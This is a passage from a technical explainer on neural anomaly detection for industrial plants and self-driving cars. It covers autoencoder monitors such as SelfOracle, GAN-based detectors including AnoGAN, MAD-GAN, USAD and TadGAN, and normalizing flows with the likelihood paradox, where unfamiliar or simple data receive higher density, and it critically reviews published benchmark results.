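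Using only the largest error can also miss faults, because some move many channels slightly. If all 50 channels shift by half a standard deviation, the mean error rises by 0.25, five times its normal variation, but the largest squared error is typically about 1.4, still under the limit of 1.6. The average of the five largest squared errors catches both this fault and a large shift in one channel. It is normally around 0.4, and rises to about 1.1 when all the channels shift and to about 2 when one channel is three standard deviations off.

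Kravchik and Shabtai used the largest error across channels as the score. They first divided each channel's error by its largest error in training, so that a naturally erratic sensor would not dominate. A glitch in one sensor can still push this score over the threshold, which is a good reason for their minimum waiting time.

### Monitoring a car that a neural network steers

Autoencoders can also monitor another neural network's inputs. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) built a monitor called SelfOracle for cars in which a neural network sets the steering angle from camera images. Like Bishop's pipeline network, the steering network can make errors on unfamiliar inputs. SelfOracle is designed to warn the driver, or a backup system, several seconds before the car crashes or leaves the road.

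The team trained autoencoders on images from normal driving in a simulator. During a drive, SelfOracle reconstructs each new camera image, calculates the mean squared error over all pixels, and averages the last few errors to reduce the effect of single odd frames. To set the threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In one example, the fitted curve has a mean of 0.038 and 1% of its area lies above 0.065, so a threshold of 0.065 gives a 1% false-positive rate. A fitted curve can also give thresholds for rates too low to measure directly from the data, if it fits well at its upper end.

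They tested it with three steering networks on three tracks, in clear weather and with darkness, rain, snow or fog that gradually grew heavier. To count as a success, the alarm had to come in a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the crash or departure from the road. The best results came from a variational autoencoder and from a simple one with a single hidden layer:

| Autoencoder and target false-positive rate (Stocco and colleagues) | Recall | False positives, normal conditions | False positives, altered conditions | Precision |
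|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| Variational, 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |
| Simple, 5% | 72% | 5.2% | 10.6% | 30% |
| Simple, 1% | 60% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 34% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% recall with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different thresholds. At the threshold that catches 77% of the failures, the monitor flags 4.6% of three-second windows in normal driving, or roughly one false alarm a minute. The stricter threshold reduces this to about one false alarm every 25 minutes but misses 44% of the failures.

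An LSTM that predicted each frame from the previous ones had an AUC of 0.915, almost the same as the variational autoencoder's 0.924. At the 5% setting it caught only 10% of the failures, though it raised no false alarms in normal driving. Its scores ranked the windows well, but the threshold from the fitted curve was much too high.

The test conditions suited a score that averages over the whole image, because rain and darkness change nearly every pixel, whereas a small obstacle changes only a few. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an object that covers 1% of the image can add at most 0.01 to the mean error, while the example threshold lies 0.027 above the normal mean. Averaging could therefore make SelfOracle miss a pedestrian, just as it makes a plant monitor miss a single faulty channel.

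*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) mainly criticizes SelfOracle for a different weakness, which is that the monitor has no information from inside the steering network. Its only connection to that network is their shared training images, so an unfamiliar image is a rough proxy for a steering error. In altered conditions, about seven in ten of the variational autoencoder's alarms came while the car was still driving safely.

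## Generative adversarial networks as monitors, from 2017

Training on squared error tends to make an autoencoder blur its output. Suppose the code for a window of data does not determine whether a valve was open (1) or closed (0), and the two are equally likely. An output of 0.5 then minimizes the expected squared error, though the valve never holds that position. The same averaging smooths sharp steps in sensor readings and fine detail in images. From 2017, researchers tried to correct this in anomaly detectors by adding a second network that learns to distinguish artificial data from real data.

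### How the two networks are trained

A generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consists of a generator G and a discriminator D. The generator turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent input, into an artificial window G(z). The discriminator receives a window, real or artificial, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts both networks using one quantity:

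V = average of log D(x) over real windows + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

The training program changes the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it. If the discriminator gives every real window 0.9 and every artificial one 0.1, V is 2 × log 0.9, or −0.21. V falls as the artificial windows become more realistic. Once they match the real ones, the highest V the discriminator can reach is 2 × log 0.5, or −1.39, by outputting 0.5 for every window.

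Adversarial training seemed likely to produce sharper reproductions, because the discriminator would immediately classify a window with a half-open valve as artificial. The discriminator's output for a new window could also serve as a second anomaly score.

That second score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the discriminator never sees a fault in training. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p / (p + q), where p and q are the densities of real and artificial windows at the input. If the generator succeeds completely, p equals q and the output is 0.5 for every normal window. For a fault that neither the plant nor the generator has produced, both densities are zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and training does not determine the output.

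### AnoGAN and the cost of searching

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues built the first GAN-based anomaly detector, AnoGAN, for scans of the retina (*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, 2017). They trained it on a million small image patches from 270 scans of healthy eyes.

The generator works in only one direction, from z to an image, so AnoGAN has to search for the z whose output is closest to the new image x. It starts from a random z, generates an image and measures the mismatch. It then calculates how the mismatch would change with each number in z and adjusts z slightly to reduce it, leaving both networks' weights fixed. After 500 such steps, the remaining mismatch becomes the anomaly score:

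A(x) = (1 − λ) · R + λ · F

R = sum of |x − G(z)| over all pixels

F = sum of |f(x) − f(G(z))| over all features

Here f(x) is the output of an intermediate layer of the discriminator, a list of features that help separate real images from artificial ones. F compares the two images by these features instead of their pixels. Schlegl and colleagues set λ to 0.1, based on earlier experiments with photographs of faces.

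On 8,192 test patches, some of which showed fluid in the retina, AnoGAN had an AUC of 0.89. An autoencoder trained with a discriminator reached only 0.73, because it tended to reproduce diseased tissue too. The discriminator's output alone reached 0.72. Schlegl and colleagues concluded that the pixel difference R works well by itself and that adding the feature term improves the results slightly.

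The search takes far more computation than an autoencoder, which needs only one forward pass per decision. Each step requires a forward pass through the networks and a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as much computation, so 500 steps take roughly the work of 1,500 forward passes. If a forward pass takes 2 milliseconds, AnoGAN takes about 3 seconds per decision. That is fast enough for a monitor that decides every 30 seconds, but too slow for one that scores SWaT's readings every second. Replaying SWaT's 449,919 test readings one at a time would take more than 15 days.

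The search can also stop at a poor match. Since it starts from a random point, the same healthy window may get a low score on one run and a high one on the next.

Later versions replaced the search with a trained encoder that estimates z in one pass. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one of them, Efficient-GAN, as much faster to run. Schlegl and colleagues made a similar change in f-AnoGAN, their 2019 successor to AnoGAN.

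### MAD-GAN and sequences of readings

AnoGAN scores single images and cannot represent time. *MAD-GAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to industrial plants by using LSTM networks for both the generator and the discriminator, but kept the search for z. The generator produces windows of 30 to 300 readings, with all channels together, so it can learn how a change in one channel follows a change in another.

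Its anomaly score for a window is a weighted sum of the residual and the discriminator's output, and the score for a single reading is the average over every window that contains it. In the published formula the two terms partly cancel, because the residual is high for suspicious windows and the discriminator's output is high for realistic ones. A working monitor has to reverse one of the terms, for example by replacing D(x) with 1 − D(x).

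Li and colleagues reported these results on SWaT:

| Method and setting (Li and colleagues) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-GAN, best F1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| MAD-GAN, best precision | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MAD-GAN, best recall | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Li and colleagues described this as nearly 100% precision and recall, but the two figures come from different settings. Attacks make up 12% of the test readings, so an alarm that never switched off would have a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 1. The best-recall setting is close to this. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 98% of normal readings, which no control room could use. Li and colleagues considered such settings acceptable because missing an attack is worse than a false alarm.

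The best-F1 setting is far better, with a false-positive rate that works out at about 0.09%, just inside a 0.1% alarm budget. But finding that setting requires attack labels, which a real plant doesn't have. On WADI, the best F1 was 0.37, compared with 0.34 for the autoencoder.

The PCA baseline also looks too weak. Kravchik and Shabtai got an F1 of 0.817 from PCA on SWaT, more than three times the PCA score Li and colleagues reported and higher than MAD-GAN's best. The two teams prepared and scored the data differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to credit the GAN with the improvement over PCA.

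To save computing time, Li and colleagues used PCA to reduce SWaT's 51 channels to five principal components, then trained the GAN on those. This discards the part of each reading that SPE measures, so the faulty reading (1, −1) from the two-thermometer example would reach the GAN as a normal input. *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that recall on SWaT rose from 7% with one component to 64% with five.

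### Unstable training and mode collapse

Li and colleagues measured recall after each of 100 rounds of training. It rose quickly in the first few rounds and then kept fluctuating, mostly above 60%. They saw similar fluctuations in Efficient-GAN.

An engineer training an autoencoder can stop when the error on held-out normal data no longer falls. The GAN objective, V, can't be used this way because it depends on both networks and can stay level while both improve or both get worse. A monitor's recall might be 95% after one round of training and 65% after the next, and an engineer without examples of faults could not tell which version to install.

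GANs can also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only part of the variety in its training data. Geiger, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *TadGAN* that training favours outputs that already pass as real over new ones that might cover the rest of the data. They say this incomplete coverage is a cause of false alarms.

Suppose a plant spends 5% of its time on a cleaning cycle, and the generator reproduces ordinary production perfectly but never generates cleaning. For a production window, the best discriminator outputs 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or 0.487, compared with 0.5 if the generator also covered cleaning. The generator's windows are therefore almost as hard to tell from real ones as they could be, so training has little error left to correct.

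In operation, the search finds no z that reproduces a cleaning window, so the residual is large during cleaning. If the engineer set the threshold from production data without cleaning, the monitor flags the whole cycle. At 2,880 decisions a day, the 5% of time spent cleaning produces 144 flagged readings, while a 0.1% alarm budget allows about three. If the plant cleans once a day, the operator sees one false alarm lasting 72 minutes.

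Including cleaning in the held-back data removes these alarms, but the highest 0.1% of scores then all come from the cleaning cycle, which raises the 99.9th-percentile threshold to their level. The false-positive rate looks right, but a fault during ordinary production has to disturb the readings as much as cleaning does before the monitor reacts. An engineer can check for this by comparing the scores from each known regime.

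The discriminator does not help in AnoGAN's score, because F compares the features of the cleaning window with those of a production window and adds to the mismatch. Its output could in theory help, since cleaning appeared only in real windows in training and the discriminator should therefore output a value close to 1 for cleaning windows.

An ordinary autoencoder is less likely to omit a regime. If cleaning takes up 5% of the time and production the rest, and the squared error is 1 on cleaning and 0.05 on production, the cleaning windows contribute about half of the total error. Learning to reproduce them therefore reduces the total substantially.

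### USAD and TadGAN

Two detectors published in 2020 put this reconstruction error back into adversarial training. Both also have an encoder, so neither needs AnoGAN's search.

Audibert, Michiardi and colleagues (2020), in *USAD*, wanted a detector that the telecoms company Orange could retrain routinely, and they considered GANs too unstable for this. They also wanted to fix a weakness of autoencoders, which is that an anomaly close to normal data gives only a small reconstruction error. USAD has one encoder and two decoders, which form two autoencoders, AE₁ and AE₂. Both learn to reproduce a normal window W. In addition, AE₂ receives AE₁'s reproduction as input, and the two train against each other on the result. AE₁ learns to make ‖W − AE₂(AE₁(W))‖ small, and AE₂ learns to make it large. In training round n, the losses are:

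Loss of AE₁ = (1/n) ‖W − AE₁(W)‖ + (1 − 1/n) ‖W − AE₂(AE₁(W))‖

Loss of AE₂ = (1/n) ‖W − AE₂(W)‖ − (1 − 1/n) ‖W − AE₂(AE₁(W))‖

In the first round, only ordinary reconstruction counts. By the tenth, the adversarial term has 90% of the weight. The anomaly score combines the same two errors:

A(W) = α ‖W − AE₁(W)‖ + β ‖W − AE₂(AE₁(W))‖, with α + β = 1

The second term is meant to amplify small anomalies. A larger β makes the monitor more sensitive at a given threshold, so it catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. An operator can change β without retraining the model. Audibert and colleagues reported high detection performance and fast training on five public data sets, including SWaT and WADI, and ran a feasibility study on 33 measurements from Orange's advertising network. *Ensemble neuroevolution based approach for multivariate time series anomaly detection* (2021), however,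 reported that USAD had the most parameters and the longest training time of the models combined in the ensemble.

The losses contain a contradiction. If AE₁ reproduces W perfectly, the loss of AE₂ becomes (2/n − 1) ‖W − AE₂(W)‖. The factor (2/n − 1) is negative from the third round on, so AE₂ lowers its loss by reproducing normal windows badly. This may explain some of the failures that *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) reports. On three of ten data sets, one of them a record of water quality, USAD returned a constant value whatever its input. On two of those three, changes of trend raised the reconstruction error and caused false alarms. USAD worked much better on SWaT, with a correlation of 0.84 between its alarms and the true labels.

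TadGAN uses two separate discriminators, which Geiger and colleagues call critics. One compares real windows with generated ones, and the other compares the encoder's codes with random latent inputs. The encoder E and generator G also minimise a cycle-consistency loss, ‖x − G(E(x))‖, so that generating from a window's code returns the original window. This loss is the same as an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

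To reduce mode collapse, TadGAN replaces V with the Wasserstein loss, the critic's average output for real windows minus its average output for generated ones. A penalty limits how sharply the critic's output can change between similar windows. When the critic maximizes this loss, the loss equals the average distance the generated windows would have to move to match the real ones, so it still gives the generator a useful direction even when the generated windows omit a whole regime.

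Geiger and colleagues tested TadGAN on 492 signals in 11 data sets, including spacecraft telemetry, and counted an anomaly as detected if any flagged stretch overlapped it. They reported a mean F1 of 0.700, the highest of the nine methods. But this figure is based on the best-performing version of the anomaly score for each data set, and choosing that version requires labels. The best single version averaged 0.629, about the same as the 0.623 of an LSTM that only forecasts the next reading. MAD-GAN averaged 0.35 and scored lower than ARIMA, a forecasting method from the 1970s, on all 11 data sets.

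In the same tests, the critic's output detected anomalies poorly when used alone, with a mean F1 of 0.290. Its F1 was 0.672 on one set of spacecraft data and zero on a set of advertising data. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the critic behaves unpredictably on anomalies because it only learned to separate real windows from generated ones. Multiplying its output by the best version of the reconstruction error raised that version's F1 from 0.618 to 0.629.

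### The family in 2026

In the 2023 comparison on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, a GAN ranked first of 27 detectors. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in the supporting information for *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, give results for 30 methods on that simulator and on a real pilot-scale distillation plant, where they used three different liquids:

| Method (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues) | Mean F1, real plant | F1, simulator |
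|---|---|---|
| TadGAN | 0.552 | 0.834 |
| LSTM-VAE-GAN | 0.527 | 0.856 |
| MAD-GAN | 0.523 | 0.866 |
| USAD | 0.529 | 0.894 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.564 | 0.878 |
| PCA | 0.545 | 0.863 |

LSTM-VAE-GAN adds a discriminator to a recurrent variational autoencoder. On the simulator, the three GANs now rank 18th, 21st and 27th. On the real plant, their average F1 of 0.534 ranks fifth among six types of method. Reconstruction methods, which include USAD and the plain autoencoder, rank sixth, but their average is low mainly because two other methods in the group did very badly.

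Of the three GANs, only TadGAN beat PCA on the plant, by 0.007, and it ranked 3rd with one liquid and 28th with another. Differences this small and unstable give an engineer no reason to accept the extra difficulty of adversarial training, though they don't show that PCA is better than the GANs.

Researchers were still developing GAN detectors in 2023, when *MTS-DVGAN* reported higher F1 scores than MAD-GAN and USAD on SWaT. By 2026 the older GAN detectors served mostly as baselines for other designs. *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) compares its method with USAD, and *FourStat* (2026) includes both USAD and MAD-GAN. But *FourStat* describes MAD-GAN as having several generators and gives it windows of five readings, whereas Li and colleagues used one generator and windows of at least 30. A MAD-GAN score in a recent comparison may therefore come from a rather different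 detector.

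## Normalizing flows, and why a high density need not mean normal

In the 1990s, Smyth's density model for antennas could use only two features. A normalizing flow is a neural network that computes a density for readings with hundreds of channels. It computes its model's density exactly, whereas a variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood and a GAN gives no density. In 2018, researchers found flows that gave unfamiliar data a higher density than the flows' own training data, which undermined what had looked like an ideal anomaly score.

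### How a flow computes a density

A flow is an invertible function f that turns a reading x into a list z of the same length. Training adjusts f until the lists for normal readings look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of any reading then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

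Here q is the density of the standard normal distribution and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The absolute value of its determinant, |det J|, is the factor by which f stretches volume around x. If f stretches a small region around x to ten times its volume, the same probability is spread over the larger region, so the density at z is a tenth of the density at x. The last term of the formula corrects for this.

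Suppose x₁ is the flow rate in a pipe and x₂ is the pressure, both measured from their normal means, and the pressure is usually twice the flow rate with a standard deviation of 0.1. A suitable flow is:

z₁ = x₁

z₂ = (x₂ − 2x₁) / 0.1

This stretches volume tenfold, and log 10 is 2.30. The log-density of two standard normal numbers is −1.84 − (z₁² + z₂²)/2, so the formula gives:

log p(x) = 0.46 − (z₁² + z₂²)/2

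At (1, 2) the pressure is exactly twice the flow rate, so z is (1, 0) and the log-density is about −0.04. At (1, 2.5), z is (1, 5) and the log-density is about −12.5, which makes the density about 270,000 times lower. Neither the flow rate nor the pressure in the second reading is unusual for its own channel, since a pressure of 2.5 is only 1.25 standard deviations from the mean. The monitor flags the reading because the pressure is no longer close to twice the flow rate.

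The flow also detects the kind of fault that reconstruction error missed in the two-thermometer example. At (6, 12), the relation holds perfectly but both values are six standard deviations too high, and the log-density is −17.5. The sum z₁² + z₂² is Hotelling's T² with both directions kept, so a linear flow is equivalent to the older T² control chart and is likewise too sensitive in directions where normal data hardly vary.

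Neural networks come in when the relation is curved or the spread changes. The example is a simple case of an affine coupling layer, which leaves part of the reading unchanged and uses it to shift and scale the rest:

y_same = x_same

y_change = (x_change + t(x_same)) × exp(s(x_same))

In the example, t is −2x₁ and s is always 2.30. In a real flow, neural networks compute both, so the layer could allow a pressure deviation of 0.1 at low flow rates and 0.5 at high ones. The networks can be as complicated as the engineer likes, because inverting the layer only requires computing s and t from the unchanged part and undoing the scaling and the shift. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. A flow stacks many such layers and varies which part stays unchanged, so that every channel eventually depends on the others.

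Training maximises the average log-density of normal readings. In the pipe example, the best divisor is therefore 0.1, the actual standard deviation. A divisor of 1 would bring every z₂ close to zero, where q is highest, but would lose the 2.30 gained from stretching. A divisor of 0.01 would gain 4.61 from stretching but lose 50 on average because z₂ would usually be far from zero.

A channel that never changes in the training data upsets this balance, because the flow can stretch it without limit, which drives its density towards infinity. Valves with only two positions cause a similar problem. Researchers usually add a little random noise to discrete training data to prevent this.

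A flow has no bottleneck, and running it forwards and then backwards returns every reading exactly, including faulty ones. The monitor therefore can't use reconstruction error as a score and depends entirely on the density.

### Flow monitors for plants and robots

In *Normalizing flows for novelty detection in industrial time series data*, an early industrial test, Schmidt and Simic (2019) trained two kinds of flow on synthetic data and on motor currents from an industrial machine. The flows outperformed the Local Outlier Factor, a conventional method that compares how crowded the data are around a point and around its neighbours.

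A single flow becomes hard to train when it covers many sensors. *Graph-Augmented Normalizing Flows for Anomaly Detection of Multiple Time Series* (Dai and Chen, 2022) splits the problem into smaller ones with a detector called GANF, which learns a graph of which sensors depend on which. An LSTM summarises each sensor's past, and a flow computes the density of its next reading given that summary and the readings of the sensors it depends on. Adding up the logs of these densities over all sensors and times gives the log-density of the window. The sum is the log of a valid joint density because the graph contains no loops.

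GANF had an AUC of 0.796 on SWaT, against 0.765 for Malhotra's LSTM autoencoder. On records from two parts of the US power grid, with 38 and 132 measuring units, it had 0.675 and 0.706, against the autoencoder's 0.556 and 0.537. The grid figures are uncertain because power engineers had labelled the events only roughly and incompletely. The SWaT figures come from an unusual set-up in which the detector trains, without labels, on the first 60% of the four days with attacks. They therefore measure how well a flow tolerates attacks in its training data, and aren't comparable with scores from detectors trained on the seven normal days.

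A side experiment by Dai and Chen suggests that a better density model is not always a better detector. On the smaller grid data set, a version that treated the sensors as independent gave the data an average log-density of 15.3, compared with 8.7 for a version that fed them all into one flow. The two versions had almost identical AUCs, at 0.641 and 0.643 respectively.

*MTGFlow*, the detector that Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Detecting Multivariate Time Series Anomalies with Zero Known Label*, replaces GANF's fixed graph with one that it recalculates for every window. It also gives each sensor's z its own mean. Zhou and colleagues again trained on data that contained anomalies:

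| Data | USAD | GANF | MTGFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.788 | 0.798 | 0.848 |
| WADI | 0.861 | 0.903 | 0.919 |
| Mars rover telemetry | 0.570 | 0.645 | 0.672 |

The rover result is poor for all three detectors. On SWaT with 60-reading windows, adding flow blocks lowered MTGFlow's AUC slightly, to 0.836 with two blocks and 0.831 with three. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models can fit the anomalies in the training data and assign them high density, though the differences in AUC are within the variation between runs.

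MTGFlow sets its threshold at the upper quartile of its training scores plus 1.5 times their interquartile range. If normal scores followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag 0.35% of them, over three times an alarm budget of 0.1%. A monitor that decides every 30 seconds would then raise about ten false alarms a day.

Flows also monitor robots. MVT-Flow, published in 2023 with the industrial-robot dataset voraus-AD, scores complete recorded movements. *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* (2024) explains that this causes a problem at runtime, because a movement still in progress is unlike any complete one, so the flow may give it a low likelihood and flag it. Its remedy was to add randomly truncated movements to the training data. In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a flow that checks in real time whether the robot's state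 and the path of the object it handles still fit the task.

Unlike reconstruction error, a density combines two checks that PCA keeps separate: whether the channels still agree with each other and whether their common level is normal. It also adjusts each channel's tolerance to the circumstances, and it can give a low score to a state between two normal regimes. In GANF, the separate terms for each sensor also show which sensor lowered the total. Some newer designs use both kinds of score. *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection via Dual-Branch Reconstruction* (2026) first reconstructs the readings and then uses a flow to model the density of the residuals.

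### Unfamiliar images with higher densities

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tried Bishop's density check with modern models. They trained Glow, a flow built from coupling layers, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house-number images averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the log-density of the house-number images was higher by about 3,300 bits on average. A monitor that flagged low densities would have passed nearly all the house-number images and flagged CIFAR-10 images instead.

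A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than new pictures of clothing. Two other kinds of model, one of them a variational autoencoder, showed the same effect. Neither stopping training early nor averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows helped. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give the animal pictures a higher density than house numbers.

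Images of a single colour scored 0.589 bits, the highest density in the test. They are the image equivalent of a set of frozen sensors.

### Why it happens

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to the spread of the data. House-number images and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average pixel values, but the variance of the house-number images is only 79% to 89% as large, depending on the colour channel. They described the house numbers as sitting "inside of" CIFAR-10. When they made images greyer, which also reduces the variance, the images' density went up.

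Suppose a plant has 100 independent channels, each with a standard normal distribution, and all of them begin to fluctuate around the same means with half their usual amplitude. The average of each squared reading falls from 1 to 0.25, which raises the average log-density by 0.375 per channel, or 37.5 in total. The total log-density has a standard deviation of about 7 during normal operation, so it is now about five standard deviations above its normal average, even though the plant is clearly behaving differently.

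This happens even though the density model in the example is perfect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explained it with entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and is written H below. OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. For normal data P, unfamiliar data Q and a model M:

average log-density of P − average log-density of Q = KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

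This difference must be positive for a detector to work. KL(Q ‖ M), the divergence between the unfamiliar data and the model, increases it, but lower entropy in the unfamiliar data reduces it. In the plant with halved fluctuations, the divergence contributes 31.8, the model's error contributes nothing, and the entropies contribute −69.3, which gives −37.5, as before. Simple or quiet data can therefore get a high density even though they differ from everything in training.

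Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, tested the role of simplicity directly by making CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging neighbouring pixels, or more complex by adding noise. They measured an image's complexity by the size of its compressed file. In all five types of flow they tried, simpler images landed closer to the centre of the normal distribution, where q is highest. In the three types that can stretch different images by different amounts, simpler images also tended to be stretched more, so both terms of the formula went up.

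The structure of the flow matters too. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines what individual coupling layers learn. A layer can use a large scale s only if its shift t almost cancels the part being changed, because otherwise z becomes large and q small. The layer therefore has to predict that part from the rest. If the two parts alternate like the squares of a chessboard, it can predict each pixel from its neighbours, which usually have a similar colour. This works for digits as well as for clothing, so a flow can learn to give a high density to almost any smooth image without learning what clothing looks like.

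This still happened when Kirichenko and colleagues hid half the image and made the layers predict the top half from the bottom half and the reverse. The first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. They also showed that a flow can tell the data sets apart when it is trained explicitly to give one a high density and the other a low one, but ordinary training on normal data alone does not push it to do so. Detection improved when they narrowed the networks that compute s and t, or when they trained the flow on features from an image-recognition network instead of pixels.

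Consecutive sensor readings, like neighboring pixels, are usually close in value. Suppose a flow has learned only that each reading equals the last one plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the sensor drifts by 0.1 per reading, the log-density falls by an average of 0.005 per reading. Over a window of 60 readings, the drift adds up to six standard deviations of the noise but lowers the total log-density by only 0.3 on average. A flow that also uses related sensors could catch the drift if it learned to rely on them enough.

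Density also depends on how the data are represented, a problem that better training cannot remove. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) pointed this out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. An invertible change of scale keeps all the information in a reading, so it should not affect whether the reading is a fault. But by the change-of-variables formula, it lowers the density where the new scale spreads readings apart and raises it where the new scale pushes them together.

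For example, a vibration sensor might report an amplitude or its logarithm. If the logarithm has a standard normal distribution, amplitudes of 1 and 0.2 have densities of 0.40 and 0.11 on the logarithmic scale, so 0.2 looks more suspicious. On the ordinary scale their densities are 0.40 and 0.55, so 1 looks more suspicious. Only a nonlinear change of scale can reverse the order like this. Converting kilopascals to bars cannot, because multiplying a channel by a constant shifts every log-density by the same amount.

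Le Lan and Dinh showed that some changes of scale make the density the same everywhere, and that others can rank points by density in any order. They concluded that a density-based detector always assumes a particular representation is the right one, and that its designer should state this assumption. Their result is a strong argument against treating density as a neutral measure of abnormality. It does not show that ordinary sensor scales work badly, because an engineer can choose a scale on which noise is roughly even. Experiments must then test whether the monitor catches faults.

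### The typical set and the frozen sensor

In the plant with 100 independent standard normal channels, the density is highest when every channel is exactly at its mean of zero. The log-density there is −50 × log 2π, or about −91.9. In a typical reading, the squares of the 100 values add up to about 100, which lowers the log-density by half that sum, about 50, to about −141.9.

Yet the plant never produces a reading at the densest point, where every channel is at its mean. The chance that all 100 channels are even within 0.1 of their means at the same moment is about 1 in 10¹¹⁰. Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near the centre. About 99.5% of readings are at a distance between 8 and 12 from the centre, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations from the means. This shell is called the typical set.

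A monitor that flags only low densities would score the all-zero reading as more normal than any real one. If a failed data link replaced every channel with its average value, the anomaly score would fall and stay low, so the monitor would raise no alarm.

Sensors more often freeze at their last value than at their mean. A density model that scores each reading separately may not react, because the frozen value was normal when it occurred. A flow that conditions on past readings can even score a frozen channel as more normal than a working one. If it predicts that each reading equals the last one plus Gaussian noise, a frozen channel always matches the prediction exactly, and the log-density rises by an average of 0.5 per reading, or 30 over a window of 60. Reconstruction error has a similar weakness because a flat signal is easy to reproduce, and tests on real plants include a frozen sensor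 that looked normal.

An upper limit on the density would catch a plant in which everything has frozen, but it may miss one frozen sensor. With 51 channels and 60 readings per channel, the log-density of a normal window has a standard deviation of about 39, assuming independent noise, so the rise of 30 from one frozen sensor is within normal variation. A separate limit for each channel would work better, because the same rise is 5.5 standard deviations for a single channel. Upper limits also use up part of the alarm budget and can produce false alarms when a healthy plant is unusually quiet, such as at low load.

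### Remedies tested on images

A typicality test flags readings whose log-density is too far from the normal average in either direction. A variant measures how far z is from the centre and flags distances that are too small or too large. Both catch the all-zero reading. They fail when an unfamiliar input falls in the typical set, as Osada and colleagues observed. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so they should lie about √3072, or 55.4, from the centre. They did, but so did the house numbers. Osada and colleagues think the house numbers would lie further out because they are unfamiliar, but that their simplicity brings them back to the same distance by coincidence.

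Typicality tests are more powerful on groups of inputs than on single inputs, because averages vary less than single values. Kirichenko and colleagues object that inputs seldom arrive in groups that are all normal or all unfamiliar. This objection is weaker for an industrial plant, where consecutive readings usually come from the same state. However, waiting to collect a group of readings delays the alarm.

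A likelihood ratio compares the flow's density with that of a second model, which captures background structure shared by many images. The ratio is meant to leave only what is specific to the training data. A complexity correction instead penalizes simple inputs, based on their compressed size, to offset the high density their simplicity gives them.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compared these remedies on ten pairs of image collections using the same type of flow. Four pairs show how differently the remedies behave. In each column heading, the training data come first and the unfamiliar data second, and the figures are AUCs:

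| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Clothing, digits | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Typicality, distance from centre | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Typicality, log-density | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| SPEM | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
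| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Each traditional remedy does much better than plain likelihood on the house numbers, but much worse than chance on at least one other pair. An engineer who could not predict the kind of fault would not know which remedy to choose. The results also depend on the flow. Plain likelihood separated digits from clothing well here, although it had failed on the same pair with Nalisnick's flow. Distance from the centre reached 0.93 on the house numbers, a case in which Osada and colleagues found it unreliable.

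SPEM, Kim and Yoon's own remedy, uses an image-recognition network trained on a large public collection to measure how similar a new image is to the normal ones. It then adds random noise to the image, with more noise for less similar images, and passes the result to the flow. The noise raises entropy, so unfamiliar images no longer get a high density just for being simple.

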